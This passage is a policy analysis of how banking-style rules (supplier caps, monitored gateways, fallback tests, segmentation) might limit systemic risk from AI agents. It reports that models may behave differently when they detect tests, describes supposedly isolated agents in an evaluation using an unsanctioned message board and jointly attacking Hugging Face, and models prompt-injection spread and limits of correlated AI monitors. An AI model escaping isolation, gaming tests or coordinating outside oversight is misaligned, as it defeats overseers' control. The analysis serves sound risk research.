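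To set an exposure limit, someone must be able to measure a link and compare it with a buffer. The nearest equivalent for agents is a cap on the share of a firm's agents that depend on one model.

The link is partly measurable. A firm can count the agents that run on a model, the requests they send to it or the money it pays the supplier, but these figures don't measure losses. An agent that drafts emails and an agent that can transfer money each count as one agent, although the second can do far more damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proposes measuring each agent's reach, which is the harm it could do if it used all its permissions. A supervisor could check permissions before any accident happens. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, and they call their monograph preliminary.

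The buffer rule is harder to apply to AI agents because, Nagaraj and Lee argue, agents have no equivalent of capital. One reason is that their harms have no common unit, since nobody can say how many leaked customer records equal one mistaken payment. Their safeguards also can't replace one another, since hiring more reviewers doesn't make a payment reversible. Nor can a reserve of any size retrieve leaked data.

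This argument is strongest for agents that act wrongly, because spare capacity doesn't help if agents keep running and send money to the wrong people. When agents stop working, however, spare capacity does act as a buffer. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents and needs 600 of them to keep its essential services running. If it caps each model at 40% of its agents, it can survive the failure of any one model. If it caps each at 20%, it can survive the failure of any two. This is the same failure condition as in the banking models, with spare capacity in place of capital.

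### Four suppliers and one base model

Now suppose the same firm caps each model supplier at 25% of its agents and uses four suppliers, with 250 agents on each. Two of the suppliers adapted their products from the same general-purpose base model. A fault in that base model stops 500 agents, even though the cap appears to limit any single fault to 250.

The firm might not notice the difference for years. Suppose each base model has a 1% chance each month of a fault that stops every agent built on it, and faults in different base models are independent.

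| | Four separate base models | Two suppliers share a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents stopped in a month | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of losing at least half the agents in a month | 0.06% | 1.01% |

The average is the same in both cases, but a severe failure is about 17 times as likely when two suppliers share a base model.

Bank regulators deal with this problem by grouping connected counterparties. If the firm did the same, it would count the two suppliers as one and find that 50% of its agents ran on a single base model. It would then have to move half of those agents to a fourth, separate base model. If only three existed, a 25% cap would allow it to run only 750 of its agents. The number of separate base models on the market therefore limits how strict a cap can be.

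The strongest objection is that the firm may not know what its suppliers have in common. Reed and colleagues note that companies in the AI supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Banks also struggle to find economic links between their counterparties, but they can start from consolidated accounts. No comparable document lists the earlier models from which an AI model was developed. Regulators could require suppliers to disclose their base models, which would solve the simplest version of the problem.

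A cap on each firm also leaves the whole market as dependent on each supplier as before. If four firms each use a different supplier, one supplier's failure stops all the agents at one firm. If all four firms divide their agents equally among the same four suppliers, it stops a quarter of the agents at every firm, which is the same total. Whether the cap helps depends on whether each firm can manage with three-quarters of its agents. If none can, one supplier's failure disables all four firms instead of one.

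### How often different models make the same mistake

Models can share faults even when they have no known common ancestor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A model from Google and another from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, which amounted to about 22% of all the questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between those two models. A register of base models would have linked the first pair but probably missed the second.

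More accurate models also had more errors in common. The errors of the four most accurate models may therefore be less independent than a firm choosing them expects.

One common defence is to ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted.

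These percentages include some agreement by chance. On a question with three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. Models also tend to favour options in certain positions, which raises the rate further. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for these preferences when it compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It finds that they share some confident errors, but the sample is small and not every result is statistically significant. There were also six questions that all four models in the comparison got wrong, and some of these questions may be faulty.

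A high rate of agreement among shared errors is also a poor guide to how often both models fail. Suppose two models each get 20 questions wrong out of 100. They share ten of those errors and give the same wrong answer on all ten, so their agreement when both are wrong is 100%. But at least one model is wrong on 30 questions, and they fail in the same way on only a third of those. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the second kind of measure, based on questions where at least one model is wrong, which is closer to what a rule on common exposure would need.

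All four papers measure models' answers to questions. They show that a firm cannot assume two models are independent just because different companies sell them, but they do not measure how often agents built on those models would take the same harmful action or stop working on the same day.

### A monitored gateway in place of a clearing house

A clearing house needs standard contracts, collateral and a way to close out a failed member.

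Agents meet these conditions only for a few kinds of work. A hub could net money that agents owe one another, but if agent A owes agent B a translation and B owes C a database check, the two obligations can't cancel out. Agents' owners could post collateral, but it would not cover harm that money cannot repair. Closing out a failed agent means giving its half-finished tasks to another agent, which needs the same passwords and permissions and an accurate record of what the first one did. That may be practical for routine payments, but much less so for a negotiation or a software project.

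An intermediary could still monitor agents, although it would have nothing to net. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents should get outside data only through vetted gateways, and that people should approve agents' payments, code and messages before these have real-world effects. Such a gateway would provide the visibility that Haldane wanted from clearing houses, and could disconnect a faulty agent from all the others at once.

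The objection to clearing houses, that they concentrate risk in a hub, applies here with more force. If every agent has to use the gateway, an outage there stops them all. If the gateway uses AI to check agents, it may have the same blind spots as they do. Adding more monitors helps less than one might expect. Nagaraj and Lee give the error of N averaged monitors, relative to the error of a single one, as

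(1 − r) / N + r

where r is the correlation between their errors and error means variance. With a correlation of 0.2, ten monitors reduce the error to 0.28 of its original level and a hundred reduce it to 0.208, but no number of monitors can bring it below 0.2.

People could do the checking instead, but that is slow. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and each check takes two minutes, the gateway needs about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. It could let most actions through and check them afterwards, but that would be too late to stop an irreversible one. Unlike a clearing house, which can cover a loss after it happens, a gateway has to prevent the loss. The case for a gateway is therefore strongest for a small number of actions that are both dangerous and hard to undo.

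### Testing and fallbacks in place of extra capital

The G-SIB surcharge needs a score for importance and a resource that makes a bank's failure less likely. A score for AI providers looks feasible, and could combine the share of agents that depend on a provider, what those agents are allowed to do, and how hard the provider would be to replace. The EU's registers of technology contracts already contain some of this information.

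Nagaraj and Lee explain why important providers might do too little to prevent failures. In their model, a firm counts harm that comes back to it but ignores harm it passes to others. Suppose a provider can pass a fault to 20 customers, and protecting each one brings a tenth of the benefit the provider gets from protecting itself. The best level of prevention for everyone is then three times what the provider would choose. With two customers, it is only 1.2 times. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limits on concentration and a charge that rises with it, modelled on the surcharge for banks.

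Capital is the part of the financial rule that carries over least well to AI agents. A provider with more capital is less likely to go bankrupt and can pay more compensation, but capital does not get a broken model working again. The nearest equivalents are stricter testing, which makes failure less likely, and requirements to have a fallback, which make failure less harmful.

The Federal Reserve could estimate how much extra capital halves a bank's chance of failure, but nobody has estimated how much extra testing would do the same for an AI agent. Capital absorbs losses from any cause, while a test finds only the faults someone thought to look for. Nagaraj and Lee add that a system able to detect a test may behave differently during it. Using yearly averages can curb window-dressing by banks, but there is no similarly simple remedy for a model that recognizes tests.

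Fallback duties are easier to justify because they do not depend on predicting the cause of a failure. But a fallback can fail when many customers need it at once. Suppose provider A handles 60% of all agents' work and provider B handles 40%, and B could increase its capacity by a fifth. Each of A's customers could pass a test in which it is the only one switching to B. But if A fails, B can take on only 8 of A's 60 percentage points, or about 13% of A's work. A useful test would therefore have many firms switch on the same day.

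### How a fault spreads between linked agents

A supplier cap and fallback duties mainly address common exposure. Agents can also pass faults to each other, which Nagaraj and Lee study with a percolation model. Each agent is linked at random to an average of c others. When one agent is compromised, for example by malicious instructions, the compromise passes along each link with probability q. The branching ratio, β = c × q, is the average number of agents that each compromised agent infects.

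If β is below 1, the outbreak fades after a few agents, however many there are in total. If β is above 1, it can reach a share S of all the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

This is how S changes when each agent has 20 links:

| Chance of passing along a link (%) | Branching ratio | Share of agents reached in a large outbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | Close to 0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 64 |
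| 10 | 2.0 | 80 |

Gai and Kapadia's banking model has a similar threshold, but extra links in that model also make each bank sturdier. Malicious instructions, however, are just as dangerous to an agent with 50 neighbours as to one with five. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, every added link raises the risk, so the banking result that dense networks rarely fail does not apply there.

This creates a problem for the supplier cap. If each supplier has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a firm that moves from one supplier to four raises the chance that at least one of them is compromised from 1% to 3.9%. The firm limits the damage to a quarter of its agents only if it also keeps each supplier's agents isolated from the others. The simulations of Mexican banks showed a comparable trade-off.

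Keeping groups apart is called segmentation. With a branching ratio of 2, an outbreak can reach 80% of the agents. If the firm divides them into four isolated segments, an outbreak that starts in one segment can still reach 80% of that segment, but only 20% of all the agents. With 16 segments, it can reach only 5%. However, an attacker who gets into every segment can again reach 80% of the agents, and getting into all of them is much easier if they share passwords or software.

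Segmentation also has to cover the messages agents read from one another, because a compromised agent may persuade others to act without breaking into anything. Suppose the branching ratio is 0.8 for technical links and 0.4 for persuasion. If a persuaded agent can infect others by either route, the two ratios add up to 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents, even though the technical links alone looked safe. If persuaded agents can only persuade others, the larger ratio, 0.8, is the relevant one and the outbreak fades. Nagaraj and Lee think the first assumption is usually right where agents share a workspace, but they have no data to confirm it.

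### The risk that more agents cannot dilute

Segmentation does not protect against a fault in a model that agents in every segment use. Nagaraj and Lee show this by splitting the harm from each agent into two parts. One part is independent of other agents and averages out when there are many agents. The other comes from a shared fault that affects all agents at once. They then calculate the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases, which economists call expected shortfall.

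In their example, independent harm averages 0.15 per agent. The shared fault occurs 3% of the time and adds 1. The worst 5% of cases include every case of the shared fault, so it is present in three-fifths of them. The expected shortfall is therefore

0.03 / 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75

The average over all cases is only 0.18. Increasing the number of agents from 1,000 to 1,000,000 leaves the 0.75 unchanged. Without the shared fault, the 0.75 would fall to 0.15.

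Using more base models can help, although adding more agents does not. The middle rows of the next table extend the calculation to several base models, each with an independent 3% chance of a fault.

| Base models behind the agents | Average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|
| One | 0.75 |
| Two, with half the agents each | 0.66 |
| Four suppliers, two of them on the same base model | 0.56 |
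| Four separate base models | 0.43 |
| No shared fault | 0.15 |

Using two base models instead of one helps less than it might seem, because it nearly doubles the chance that at least one has a fault. The hidden connection in the supplier example removes about 40% of the benefit of using four. These figures assume that faults in different models are independent, and the evidence on shared errors gives reason to doubt that.

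Even agents with no model in common may fail together if they copy one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee derive this result by assuming that stress increases copying, which nobody has tested. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic study of herding among finance professionals, using language models instead. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so they herded less. But models instructed to maximize profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. The experiment did not test whether stress also makes models follow the crowd.

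The threshold, the effect of segmentation and the minimum risk therefore follow from assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations closely match their formulas, but because the simulations use the same assumptions, they check the algebra and provide little evidence about real agents. The values they chose are illustrative, and they call calibration the central open problem. The existing measurements cover how often models give the same wrong answers and how they behave in a herding experiment.

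Other work on agents in finance is at the same stage. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) presents a stylized model in which risk depends on how varied the agents are, how tightly their actions are coupled, how concentrated their infrastructure is and how much supervisors can see. Gong also studies how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents, but says this does not validate the full model.

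### Links that agents create themselves

Exposure limits apply to links that banks record in contracts and accounts, but two agents can be linked simply because one can write to a file that the other reads.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to an August report by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and many of them joined the attack.

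A register of declared links would have shown no connections between these agents, so the percolation model applied to it would have given a branching ratio of zero. A cap on suppliers would not have helped either, because it governs how customers spread their agents among developers, and these agents were in a test and belonged to a single developer. A gateway could have stopped the messages only if the agents had no other way to communicate.

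The incident does not show that segmentation is useless, because the agents' isolation was a form of segmentation that existed in the design but not in practice. This suggests that rules should cover what agents can reach, such as networks, shared files and passwords, and that supervisors should compare actual traffic with declared links. The incident is a single case from an evaluation of hacking skills, so it is weak evidence about how often agents that process invoices or book travel would form links of their own.

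Agents can also change their links much faster than banks can. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent can recruit other AI systems as assistants and change its methods as it works. A register that a firm updates once a year may be wrong within hours. Banks also adapt to rules, but they usually have to negotiate with another party to change their exposures.

Attackers adapt too. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable methods. The share going into undetectable methods rises from 14% when the defender spends nothing on detection to 99.8% when it spends heavily, and the harm from those methods more than doubles. This result depends on the attacker's effort being fixed, and the harm could fall if better detection led some attackers to give up. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a monitored gateway only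 by the number of attacks it catches.

### Acting before the losses are known

Yellen's argument for acting without certainty is strongest for measures that clearly reduce risk and do little harm if the theory behind them is wrong. The equivalent rules for AI agents vary widely in how well they meet this standard.

A requirement to disclose base models is the easiest to defend. It costs little, it helps firms whether the main danger is contagion or common exposure, and regulators can withdraw it. Joint tests of fallbacks cost more, but they also make sense under almost any theory of what might go wrong.

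The case for a strict supplier cap is weaker. It reduces common exposure if the suppliers' models are independent, but it can increase contagion if firms do not separate the agents that use those models. The cap may also push firms towards worse models. If the best model makes errors on 5% of tasks and the next three each make errors on 8%, a firm that switches from using only the best model to using all four equally raises its error rate from 5% to 7.25%. It would make these extra errors every day in return for protection against a rare failure.

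A mandatory gateway could do the most damage if it were a mistake. Every agent would depend on it, and removing it would be expensive because firms would have built their systems around it.

Any of these rules could also apply to the wrong part of the system. A cap on model suppliers might be well designed for 2026 but miss the main danger a few years later, if most agents by then used the same messaging service or the same software for assigning tasks. A firm with four separate base models could comply fully and still lose all its agents to one fault in that software.

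Waiting also has a drawback, because a cap on AI models would be easier to introduce while few firms exceeded it, as seems to have been true of the 25% limit for banks. Once firms have built thousands of agents around one model, complying would mean replacing systems they use every day, and regulators would face pressure to grant exemptions.

Regulators could reduce both risks by starting with a duty to report. A firm would tell its supervisor whenever more than 25% of its agents, or of its agents with permission to move money, depended on one base model or one shared service. If the threshold were wrong, firms would do some unnecessary paperwork. Supervisors would learn where dependence was growing before they had to decide whether to limit it. They could also use outage reports to measure how often different models fail in the same week, instead of assuming that failures are independent,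 as the supplier example does.
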